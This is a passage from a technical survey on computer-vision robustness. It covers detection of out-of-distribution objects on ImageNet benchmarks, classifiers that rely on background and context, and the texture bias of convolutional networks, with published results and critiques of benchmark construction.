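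Contamination also penalizes better classifiers. In one test picture, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet-1K class. The ViT recognized the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which counted as an error. ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected the picture, which counted as correct.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures, the ViT's FPR95 fell on every set they examined, in some cases by more than half. On Species, it fell by 25.6% with MSP and 33.2% with the Mahalanobis score, so the contamination had made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

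They built NINCO as a replacement. They checked all 5,879 pictures themselves, with the ViT's top five predictions on screen to help them remember the 1,000 known classes, and dropped any picture they were unsure about. They were also strict about class definitions, and excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet-1K class has the general name "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals were kept because, unlike sea lions, they have no external ears.

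NINCO's 64 classes were chosen to be varied and difficult, not at random, so a detector's average over them does not estimate how often it would miss new objects in ordinary use.

### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO is clean, but only one of its 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K. More than half come from Species, and the rest from sources such as Flickr and collections of food photographs and objects found in nursing homes. Yang and colleagues worry that images from a new source may differ from ImageNet's in ways unrelated to the object, and that a detector could respond to those differences.

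Their alternative, ImageNet-OOD, takes all its pictures from ImageNet-21K to keep covariate shift small. It has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, including anvils, chandeliers, sushi and ice-resurfacing machines. They built it in several steps:

- They removed the ImageNet-1K classes themselves, along with every broader or narrower class in WordNet.
- They set out to remove everything under "organism", because WordNet's categories for living things are inconsistent. "Herbivore", for instance, is not listed above "cattle".
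- This left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so they kept only the "sisters" of known classes, meaning classes with the same direct parent. The sisters of "microwave" include "oven" and "coffee maker".
- They compared example pictures for 13,831 pairs of classes and picked 1,000 classes that people could tell apart from the known ones.
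- They removed borderline classes, like the cat for a classifier of dogs and vehicles.
- Finally, they examined the 1,000 pictures most similar to ImageNet-1K's and discarded the ambiguous ones.

The manual selection took about 20 hours and a final review another six. The published list still includes some people and plants, such as "nurse" and "mulberry", but no animals. ImageNet-OOD therefore can't test cases like the fur seal, even though a large share of ImageNet-1K's classes are animals.

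Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC for separating ordinary ImageNet-1K pictures from each of two sets of new objects. Four of the scores have not yet been described in this report. Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. ViM adds to the energy score a measure of how far the features are from the main directions of the training features. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH-B sets most features to zero and the rest to the same value.

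| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

On OpenImage-O, the best method, ASH-B, beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B did slightly worse than MSP, and the largest gain by any method was 0.9 points. In a separate test on ResNet-50, the older methods ODIN and OpenMax also gained more on OpenImage-O (3.4 points) than on ImageNet-OOD (about one point).

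The newer scores were probably responding mostly to something other than the new object. Yang and colleagues examined the pictures where the scores disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures with text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more such pictures. Contamination is unlikely to explain the result, since OpenImage-O is one of the cleanest sets.

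But the comparison does not fully isolate style. The classes in ImageNet-OOD are siblings of known classes, so the objects may also be harder to distinguish, and MSP also did worse there, by almost five points. The contrast is good evidence that a gain on OpenImage-O need not carry over to new objects in familiar-looking pictures. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gain came from style alone, which is why the study also compared images at matched distances from the training set.

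### Vision-language models and newer classifiers

In 2025, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared conventional and CLIP-based detectors on ImageNet-1K. In the table, "near" is the average AUROC over NINCO and SSB-hard, and "far" is the average over iNaturalist plants, textures and OpenImage-O. SCALE multiplies an image's features by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones.

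| Detector | Model | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| SCALE | ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| MCM | CLIP, medium | 68.9% | 91.3% |
| NegLabel | CLIP, medium | 73.2% | 94.7% |
| MCM | CLIP, large | 73.3% | 91.5% |
| NegLabel | CLIP, large | 77.9% | 94.8% |
| COOkeD | ResNet-50 and large CLIP | 81.7% | 95.2% |

CLIP is much better at detecting far classes than near ones. Even the large CLIP model with MCM, which is roughly MSP applied to CLIP, did worse on near classes than MSP on ResNet-50. NegLabel does better, but it adds words distant from the class names, so it would tend to skip "fur seal" if "sea lion" is a class name. This may be one reason near classes remain hard for it.

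COOkeD averages the class probabilities of three classifiers: a conventional one, CLIP given the class names, and a single layer trained on CLIP's features. It flags a picture when the averaged probabilities are widely spread across the classes. If the classifiers disagree about an unknown object, the average is spread out even when each classifier is confident.

New objects are also easier to detect when the class list is shorter, because they have fewer classes to resemble. With the same test pictures but only 200 known classes, MCM on the medium CLIP model scored 84.6% on near classes instead of 68.9%.

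Contamination makes the near scores harder to interpret. If 41.6% of SSB-hard pictures contain known objects, and even a perfect detector cannot separate those from ordinary pictures, it will order only half of the pairs involving them correctly. Its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about 79%, and its near average at most about 90%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also list a near score of 95.2% for a method called CombOOD, which they took from a public leaderboard. They had trouble running the method in their other tests. A score above that maximum needs independent confirmation, unless the leaderboard uses a cleaner version of SSB-hard.

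However, contamination does not fully explain the gap between near and far sets. A smaller version of COOkeD scored 82.2% on NINCO alone and 93.0% on iNaturalist plants, though both sets are nearly free of known objects.

SCALE performs well on ResNet-50 but much worse on newer networks. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the problem to SCALE's scaling factor, e raised to the power r, where r is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the largest ones. ResNet-50 sets negative features to zero, so r is always at least 1. ConvNeXt and ViT keep negative features, which can make r small or negative. Averaged over near and far sets, SCALE's AUROC was 90.4% on ResNet-50, 60.1% on a small ConvNeXt and 68.6% on a ViT.

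Their own method sorts the features of each known image by size, then averages the values at each rank across many images. For a new image, it keeps the order of the features but replaces their values with these averages, then computes the energy score. The results were more even, at 86.6%, 83.3% and 81.5% on the same three networks.

Its benefit for near classes was mixed. On ResNet-50, it improved on the plain energy score by 4.8 points on iNaturalist plants and 3.5 on NINCO, but scored 0.8 lower on SSB-hard.

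A more accurate classifier is not always better at detecting objects from outside its training classes. A larger ConvNeXt classified 83.7% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, compared with 76.2% for ResNet-50. But with the plain energy score, the ConvNeXt's detection AUROC was 59.4%, compared with 84.0% for ResNet-50.

### What "unknown" means after pretraining

The ViT that accepted 98% of fur seals was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes fur seals, before it was trained on ImageNet-1K. Fur seals were therefore probably not new to the network, even though they are not among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

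*Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) explicitly allows the test images to overlap with the pretraining data. An "unknown" object in these experiments is therefore one that is not on the list of classes, though the vision-language model may have seen it thousands of times during pretraining.

This definition suits a user who wants the system to decline anything not on the list. It is less useful for predicting how a detector will handle an object nobody anticipated, because the detector might do well on unlisted objects using what it learned about them in pretraining.

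Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for that effect in 2023. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K clearly improved detection on NINCO, especially for scores computed from the features. But when they compared a model with and without this pretraining, the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K did not benefit noticeably more than the others. Pretraining seems to have produced better features in general. The type of pretraining also mattered, since several networks pretrained with CLIP and then trained on ImageNet-1K were among the most accurate in the study but surprisingly poor detectors.

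Methods that give CLIP extra names raise the issue more directly. Earlier researchers got strong results on small benchmarks by giving CLIP the names of the unknown classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that this may be an unfair advantage. NegLabel does not use the test classes, but its words come from WordNet, as do ImageNet-21K's class names, so they may still include the exact name of a test object.

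Chen and colleagues use a simple model to explain when extra names help. Suppose each added name matches a known image with probability 0.05 and an unknown image with probability 0.10, independently of the other names. With 100 names, known images match 5 on average and unknown images match 10, with standard deviations of about 2 and 3, so the two groups overlap. With 10,000 names, the averages are 500 and 1,000 and the standard deviations are about 22 and 30, so the groups hardly overlap.

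In practice, the benefit of adding words peaks and then declines. The method first adds the words least similar to the known classes, so later words are closer to those classes and match their images more often. A larger dictionary also brings in rare words that match almost nothing, and synonyms that add little evidence because they match the same images.

One solution is to add broad descriptions such as "white creature" and "valuable item", which improved FPR95 by 7.89% over NegLabel. Unlike specific names from a dictionary, these phrases could also match an object that has no name yet.

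## When a known object appears on an unusual background

ImageNet-1K has a correct label for a cow on a beach ("ox") but none for a fur seal, so misclassifying the cow is a failure of the classifier rather than the result of a missing label.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a test of Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, on three photographs of cows. The top label for cows in a pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. The top five labels for a 'beach' photograph included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. Another seaside photograph was labelled "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are too few to establish a pattern, but larger experiments have found the same one.

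### How training rewards the background

Each training step adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it assigns to a picture's correct label. This strengthens the influence of any feature that helps, whether it belongs to the object or to its surroundings. If most pictures of waterbirds show water, a stronger link from water to "waterbird" lowers the average error.

The background can also be easier to detect than the object. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, argue that a second object or surface is a useful cue for the first when it often appears with it and is easier to detect. They use size as a rough measure of how easy something is to detect. A lake, for example, usually takes up more of a picture than the bird on it.

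Suppose a training set has 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A classifier that labels every picture with water "waterbird" and every other picture "landbird" is right 95% of the time. If the pairing is reversed, with 95% of the waterbirds on land and 95% of the landbirds on water, its accuracy falls to 5%. A test set from the same source as the training pictures would not reveal this problem, because the classifier would score 95% on it too.

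A network that uses the bird's shape as well as the background can still misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds. In this training set, land is 19 times as common behind landbirds as behind waterbirds, so a land background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. Suppose a waterbird on land has a shape that favours "waterbird" by 9 to 1. If shape and background are independent within each class, the combined odds are 9 to 19, and the probability of "waterbird" is only 32%. The classifier mislabels this bird even though it weighs the evidence exactly as its training data warrant. If a clearer view raised the odds from shape to 99 to 1, the probability would be 84%.

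Real image collections pair objects with places in a similar way. Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) point out in *FOCUS* that a web search for an object mostly returns pictures of it in its usual setting. They built their dataset partly from searches for odd combinations, such as a ship on grass, but 1,606 of its 1,761 ships are still on water.

### Three effects that look alike

A classifier could mislabel a cow on a beach because the grass that usually supports "cow" is missing, or because the sand and sea support another label, such as "seashore". If an experimenter made the picture by pasting a cow onto a beach, ragged edges or mismatched lighting, which don't occur in ordinary photographs, could also cause the error. An experiment that ignores these artefacts could overstate the effect of the background.

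A plain background supports no other label, but it can have effects beyond removing the grass. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses controls of this kind, placing cut-out objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five object detectors and found that the number of missed objects rose on average by 13% on solid colours and by 32% on smooth noise.

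### Animals at new camera locations

Beery and colleagues studied the problem using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Their dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest and covers 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and on pictures from nine new locations. The table gives the share of pictures it got wrong.

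| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the pictures more than halved the error at both familiar and new locations, but the error at new locations was still more than twice as high. The wider surroundings can't be the only cause of this gap. A cropped picture still shows some ground and vegetation, and the locations differ in lighting and equipment, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

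These are real photographs, so they have no pasting artefacts. But the comparison can't separate the effect of losing a familiar background from the effect of seeing a misleading one. Each location has its own mix of species, so if a new place resembles a training location, the classifier might predict the animals common at that training location.

*Context is All You Need*, which corrected a classifier's features on a picture of a cow on a beach, applied the same method to a classifier trained on a single camera from this dataset. Adding the training location's average features did little at low strength and lowered accuracy at high strength. Subtracting the new location's average features helped, and the best combination of the two raised average accuracy by about 10%. This suggests that unfamiliar features did more harm than the absence of familiar ones, but a location's average features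 also reflect its lighting, camera and animals. The experiment also used an old network, VGG19.

*WildIng* (2026) extends the question from single cameras to whole regions, using these pictures and others from the Serengeti. Moving between continents changes the species as well as the background, so the cause of an error is harder to identify.

### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for the artefacts that pasting leaves in an image. They grouped some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and fish. They then cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture, from the same class or from a class chosen at random. Both versions contain pasting artefacts, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's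 class.

The table shows the most accurate of five networks trained on all of ImageNet and the most accurate of five trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Pasted onto a background from the same class | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| Pasted onto a background from a random class | 77.6% | 78.0% |
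| Background only | 20.6% | 45.7% |

The ImageNet network's accuracy was 19.2 points lower on pictures with random backgrounds than on the original pictures. Of that drop, 11.4 points occurred even when the background came from the right class, and the remaining 7.8 points are the effect of the background's class. Not all of the 11.4 points are due to artefacts, because a same-class background could still be unusual for the object, as when a penguin appears in a tree.

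That effect was 13.0 points for the network trained on the nine classes. It ranged from 6 to 22 points across all ten networks and was generally smaller for those trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues looked at whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of pictures explained this difference, but found no evidence for either.

A random background removes the evidence that an object's usual background provides, and it may add evidence for a wrong class. Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make a network answer with the background's class. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. With the most effective insect background, the network classified 52% of objects from other classes as insects. These figures describe the worst case, because the backgrounds were chosen to cause errors, unlike those in ordinary photographs.

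Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks need the background to correctly classify about 35% of the pictures. They counted a picture if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the same object was on a random background. A ragged cut-out or a misleading background could also cause that failure, so 35% is probably too high.

### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset has two classes, landbirds and waterbirds, with every bird pasted onto a photograph of land or water. Most training pictures show the birds on their usual backgrounds. Pasting artefacts are present in the usual combinations as well as the unusual ones. But the dataset can't separate the effect of losing the usual background from the effect of adding a misleading one, because a waterbird that isn't on water is always on land.

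The standard measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background. With the 95% pairing described above, a classifier that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

In Madras and Zemel's runs, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of only 60%, although it clearly used the bird as well as the background.

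Sagawa and colleagues raised the figure to 89% with *group DRO*, which minimizes the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error over all training pictures. The method can also add a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's error, which gives small groups extra weight. With a constant of 1, a group of 50 pictures gets an addition of 0.14 and a group of 950 gets only 0.03.

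Group DRO requires a background label for every training picture. Sampling the four groups more evenly also uses these labels but is much simpler, and it reached 85%. Sampling only the two classes more evenly reached 66%, so most of the improvement came from using the background labels.

### Photographs with the usual background missing, or the usual object missing

Madras and Zemel also looked for unusual combinations in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines for both objects and surfaces such as grass and sky. The task is to say whether a given object is in the picture. For each object, they found the things that usually accompany it and take up more space, such as road for cars and grass for cows. This gave them two kinds of difficult picture:

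- A *hard positive* contains the object without its usual company, such as a cow on pavement.
- A *hard negative* has the usual company without the object, such as a street with no cars.

This is the clearest separation of the two background effects in real photographs. A hard positive tests the loss of a helpful background, although the new surroundings may also mislead the classifier. In a hard negative the object is absent, so the classifier can only base a "yes" on the rest of the picture. For nearly all of the 171 objects and surfaces tested, both kinds had a higher average error than other pictures with the same correct answer.

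Some of the errors were extreme. The network's reported loss corresponds to a 0.07% probability of a car in a picture of a living room with a toy car on a shelf, and a 98% probability of a car in a picture of an empty street. Madras and Zemel chose these two examples because group DRO improved on them the most, so they are not typical.

Hard positives can be unusual in more than their background. A photograph of the inside of an aeroplane, for example, has no sky but also doesn't show the plane's familiar outline. Madras and Zemel therefore tried another definition, which compares a picture's captions with the average caption for pictures of the object. The table gives the AUROC on difficult pictures under each definition, with Waterbirds for comparison. The AUROC here measures how well the network separates the two possible answers, not how well it detects OOD inputs.

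| Difficult pictures | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 92.9% |
| COCO, by accompanying objects | 86.5% | 91.1% |
| COCO, by captions | 82.6% | 84.9% |

Group DRO gained 24 points on Waterbirds but only 5 and 2 on the real photographs. The background labels in Waterbirds capture exactly what changes between training and testing, but a real scene can be unusual in ways that aren't labelled. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary photographs. The COCO averages cover 12 objects with especially large gaps, so they aren't representative of typical objects.

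### Familiar objects in uncommon settings

FOCUS contains about 21,000 real photographs of ten kinds of object, with labels for time of day, weather and location. Whether a setting is uncommon depends on the object. Water, for example, is a common setting for ships but not for planes. The table shows how many points of accuracy four models lost when each attribute was uncommon.

| Model | Time of day | Weather | Location |
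|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| Vision transformer | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

Location is the closest to a pure change of background, but other things change with it. A plane on water, for example, is usually a seaplane, which has floats and looks different from an airliner. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. The models could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K labels, and Kattakinda and Feizi counted every label outside the ten kinds of object as an error, so "seashore" was marked wrong even when the picture showed one.

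For every model, accuracy fell further when two attributes were uncommon than when only one was. Zhao and colleagues found that combined changes can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. In their tests, an unusual pose lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.4 points and an unusual context by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 24.5.

Kattakinda and Feizi then retrained only the last layer of each conventional classifier on 70% of the FOCUS pictures. On the remaining pictures, the vision transformer gained 40 points when one attribute was uncommon and 56 when two were. The earlier layers had not changed, so their features must already have contained much of the information needed to recognize the objects. Part of the gain may have come from the labels in the new training pictures, which all named objects and would have discouraged answers such as "seashore".

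### When the background is useful evidence

A classifier that ignored the background would avoid these errors but make others. In the waterbird example, if the shape of some birds indicates the right class nine times in ten, a classifier that used only shape would get 90% of those birds right. One that combined shape and background would always predict the class that matched the background, because the background's odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the shape's odds of 9 to 1. It would get 95% right on the training data but only 5% with the pairing reversed, while the shape-only classifier would still get 90%. For these birds, using the background improves accuracy only if more than 90% of them appear in their usual places.

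Xiao and colleagues tested the trade-off by training a network on pictures with random backgrounds. Compared with a network trained on the originals, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on random backgrounds and 22.3 points more accurate when every background came from a wrong class. But it was less accurate on the original pictures. Some of that drop may come from training on cut-out objects, so the result doesn't show exactly how much the original backgrounds helped.

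Madras and Zemel give an example in which the background helps. One COCO photograph focuses on a giraffe, with several small cows in a grassy field behind it. The losses they report imply that the ordinary network gave "cow" a probability of about 74%, while the group DRO network gave it only about 25%. Group DRO did better on a cow on pavement, with a probability of 50%, compared with about 0.6% for the ordinary network. More generally, methods that did better on difficult pictures tended to do worse on easy ones.

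A network can use the background and still classify by the object when the two conflict, so the trade-off is not strict. Of the five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, the most accurate was better than the least accurate at classifying backgrounds alone (45.7% against 41.5%), but was less affected by a background from the wrong class (an accuracy gap of 13.0 points against 22.0).

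### Object detectors

Unusual contexts roughly halved one object detector's score in the OOD-CV tests. ContextShift looks at what goes wrong.

Zlotnikov and colleagues took COCO pictures that contained a single object and replaced the background with a scene that had no other detectable objects. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. A detector that originally missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a rise of 227%. False detections fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors mostly reported nothing instead of naming the wrong object.

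To measure how well an object fits a scene, they used *normalized pointwise mutual information*. This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI = log₂[P(object, scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log₂ P(object, scene)

Suppose an object appears in 10% of pictures and a type of scene in 1%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.1% of pictures. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 5 and the NPMI is log₂(5) / −log₂(0.005) = 2.32 / 7.64, or about 0.30. An NPMI of zero means no association. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

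Zlotnikov and colleagues divided the altered pictures into five groups by this score, then checked whether the detector proposed any box that roughly matched the object, however low its confidence. The table shows the change from the original pictures.

| Fit between object and scene | Objects with a matching box | Confidence when there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
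| Best fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Many objects in badly fitting scenes got no box at all, so a lower confidence threshold would recover only some of the missed objects. The middle group is a rough control for pasting artefacts because its pictures are also composites. They lost only 3.6% of the matching boxes, so artefacts alone probably don't explain the much larger loss in the worst group.

The loss in the best-fitting scenes is more surprising. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a typical scene creates precise expectations about an object's size, lighting and position, which a pasted object may violate. That doesn't fully explain why they found a weaker version of the same pattern in unaltered photographs, where no objects had been pasted. In those photographs, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the worst-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the best-fitting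 fifth. Typical scenes may also be more crowded, with smaller objects that are harder to find.

Training on altered pictures reduced the problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one detector with about 11,000 extra pictures, roughly 9% of the training set, in which they had changed the background or an object's size, angle or position. On ordinary photographs, it missed 9% to 21% fewer objects, depending on the type of change, and its overall score improved slightly. Xiao and colleagues had found worse performance on ordinary pictures, but they gave every training picture a random background. Training on a small share of altered pictures may weaken the link a model learns between object and place without removing it.

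### Vision-language models

CLIP had the smallest drop for unusual locations in FOCUS, at 15 points, compared with 20 for ResNet-50. Its training captions probably describe more varied scenes than ImageNet's pictures show, but a 15-point drop is still large.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models that can answer questions about a picture. The task was to determine whether a picture contained a given object, such as a car. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on ordinary cases to 65.1% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's fell from 91.1% to 63.5%, and the open model InternVL2.5's fell from 91.7% to 58.5%.

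These drops don't isolate the effect of backgrounds. Lin and colleagues count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or has an unusual form. To find such cases, they used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, and called a case hard if both models gave the object's name a low score or ranked another name above it. A small object in the corner of a picture could meet that test on any background.

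The selection also favours cases that are difficult for models like CLIP, much as ImageNet-O favours pictures that fooled ResNet-50. Replacing the two models used for selection changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most about two points, but the replacements were also trained to match pictures with text.

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed results. On hard cases, Gemini's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell even on ordinary cases, from 92.0% to 78.1%. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

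## When a known object appears in an unusual style or texture

Cropping pictures to the animal roughly halved the errors at new camera-trap locations, but it can't help with a pencil drawing of a cow, because the drawing changes how the cow itself looks.

### What each change removes

Stylistic shift includes changes of medium, such as a sketch or a toy, and changes of surface, such as an odd paint job on a real car. Image corruptions, such as blur, are a separate kind of covariate shift, but they remove some of the same information that stylistic shift does.

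| Change | Example | Removed or replaced | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | pencil sketch of a cow | colour, hair, most shading | outline and main inner lines |
| Medium | oil painting of a cow | hair, replaced by brushstrokes | rough shape, most colours |
| Medium | plush toy cow | hide, replaced by fabric; natural proportions | arrangement of parts, colour pattern |
| Surface texture | car painted to look like a hot dog | ordinary paintwork | the car's full shape, in an ordinary photograph |
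| Corruption | out-of-focus photograph of a cow | fine detail, sharp edges | colours, coarse shape |

The toy is a stylistic shift only if the user wants it labelled "cow". A farmer who is counting livestock does not.

An unusual texture on a real object reduces a classifier's accuracy only moderately. For their OOD-CV tests, Zhao and colleagues found pictures of such objects with searches like "car+hotdog". The unusual textures lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by nine points.

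A network that is more robust to corruption may still perform badly on a new style. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) expresses each network's error on altered pictures as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50's relative error was 76.7% for corruptions but 92% for pictures that an algorithm had redrawn in another style, which was higher than for any single type of corruption.

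### A cat with an elephant's skin

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture indicate the same label, as when a cat's outline comes with a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues first removed the texture by reducing objects to black silhouettes or edge drawings. Networks did much worse on these than people. But a silhouette differs from a photograph in many ways, so the networks may have failed for reasons other than the missing texture.

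Their main experiment instead uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. To make one, they took a photograph of a cat on a white background and a close-up of elephant skin. An algorithm called *style transfer* then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its features in a trained network match the cat photograph's features at each location, which preserves the contours. The features must also match the skin's statistics, meaning how strongly pairs of features occur together, regardless of location. The result is a cat-shaped figure with grey, wrinkled skin.

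ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 81.4% to "Indian elephant" for the elephant skin alone, and 71.1% to "tabby cat" for an ordinary photograph of the cat. For the combined picture, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant". Its next two predictions were "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". The three probabilities added up to 99.9%, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

The full set has 1,280 pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape and a texture from 16 categories. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so 1,200 contain a conflict. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

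*Shape bias* is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network's answer matches the shape for 15 pictures out of 100, the texture for 45, and neither for 40. Its shape bias is 15 / (15 + 45), or 25%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
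| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The gap between people and networks persisted in several checks. Another ten people, told to choose the texture, still often chose the shape. Deeper networks also preferred texture, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs. This preference for texture was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's outline with another object's texture instead of using style transfer, so its strength depends partly on how they made the pictures.

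### Training on stylized pictures

Geirhos and colleagues built *Stylized-ImageNet* to find out whether the architecture or the training data caused this preference. They redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. One cat might have Cubist brushwork and another watercolour washes, so texture no longer predicts the label. The table shows how often the correct label was among ResNet-50's top five answers.

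| Training pictures | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The features the network learned from photographs hardly transferred to the stylized pictures, but those it learned from the stylized pictures transferred well to photographs. Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change in architecture, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training pictures.

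A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels helps to explain why ImageNet encourages reliance on texture. It reached 70.0% on ImageNet by the same top-five measure, but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on Stylized-ImageNet. Small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

Training only on stylized images lowered top-one accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then on the ordinary photographs alone brought it to 76.7%.

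Geirhos and colleagues also argue that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust to distortion, but their results are mixed. In one set of tests, the network trained only on stylized pictures beat the ordinary network on almost every distortion except blur. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions, its corruption error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's, at 77.3% against 76.7%. It did better on noise and worse on blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Training on both stylized pictures and ordinary photographs lowered the error to 69.3%. If shape bias alone produced robustness, the network trained only on stylized pictures should have clearly done better on ImageNet-C too. However, its lower accuracy on clean photographs may have hidden some of the benefit.

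### Objections to the pictures and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test favours texture in networks and shape in people. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so in the picture of a cat with elephant skin, the skin takes up more space than the cat does. It carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

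Some of the pictures are also hard to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name the shape or the texture and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. The low agreement on textures is a weakness of the pictures, but it doesn't explain why networks preferred texture, the cue people found harder.

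The shape bias score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise without any improvement on shapes. A network that gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers has a shape bias of 25%. If its texture answers fall to 20 while its shape answers stay at 20, its shape bias rises to 50%.

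The measured preference for texture also depends on which answers are permitted. Averaged over many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues found that the top answer matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. When they restricted the answers to a preselected group of classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either cue rises from 16% to 40%, although the networks and pictures are the same. Texture matches are more common in both cases, so the choice of permitted answers affects the size of the preference more than its direction.

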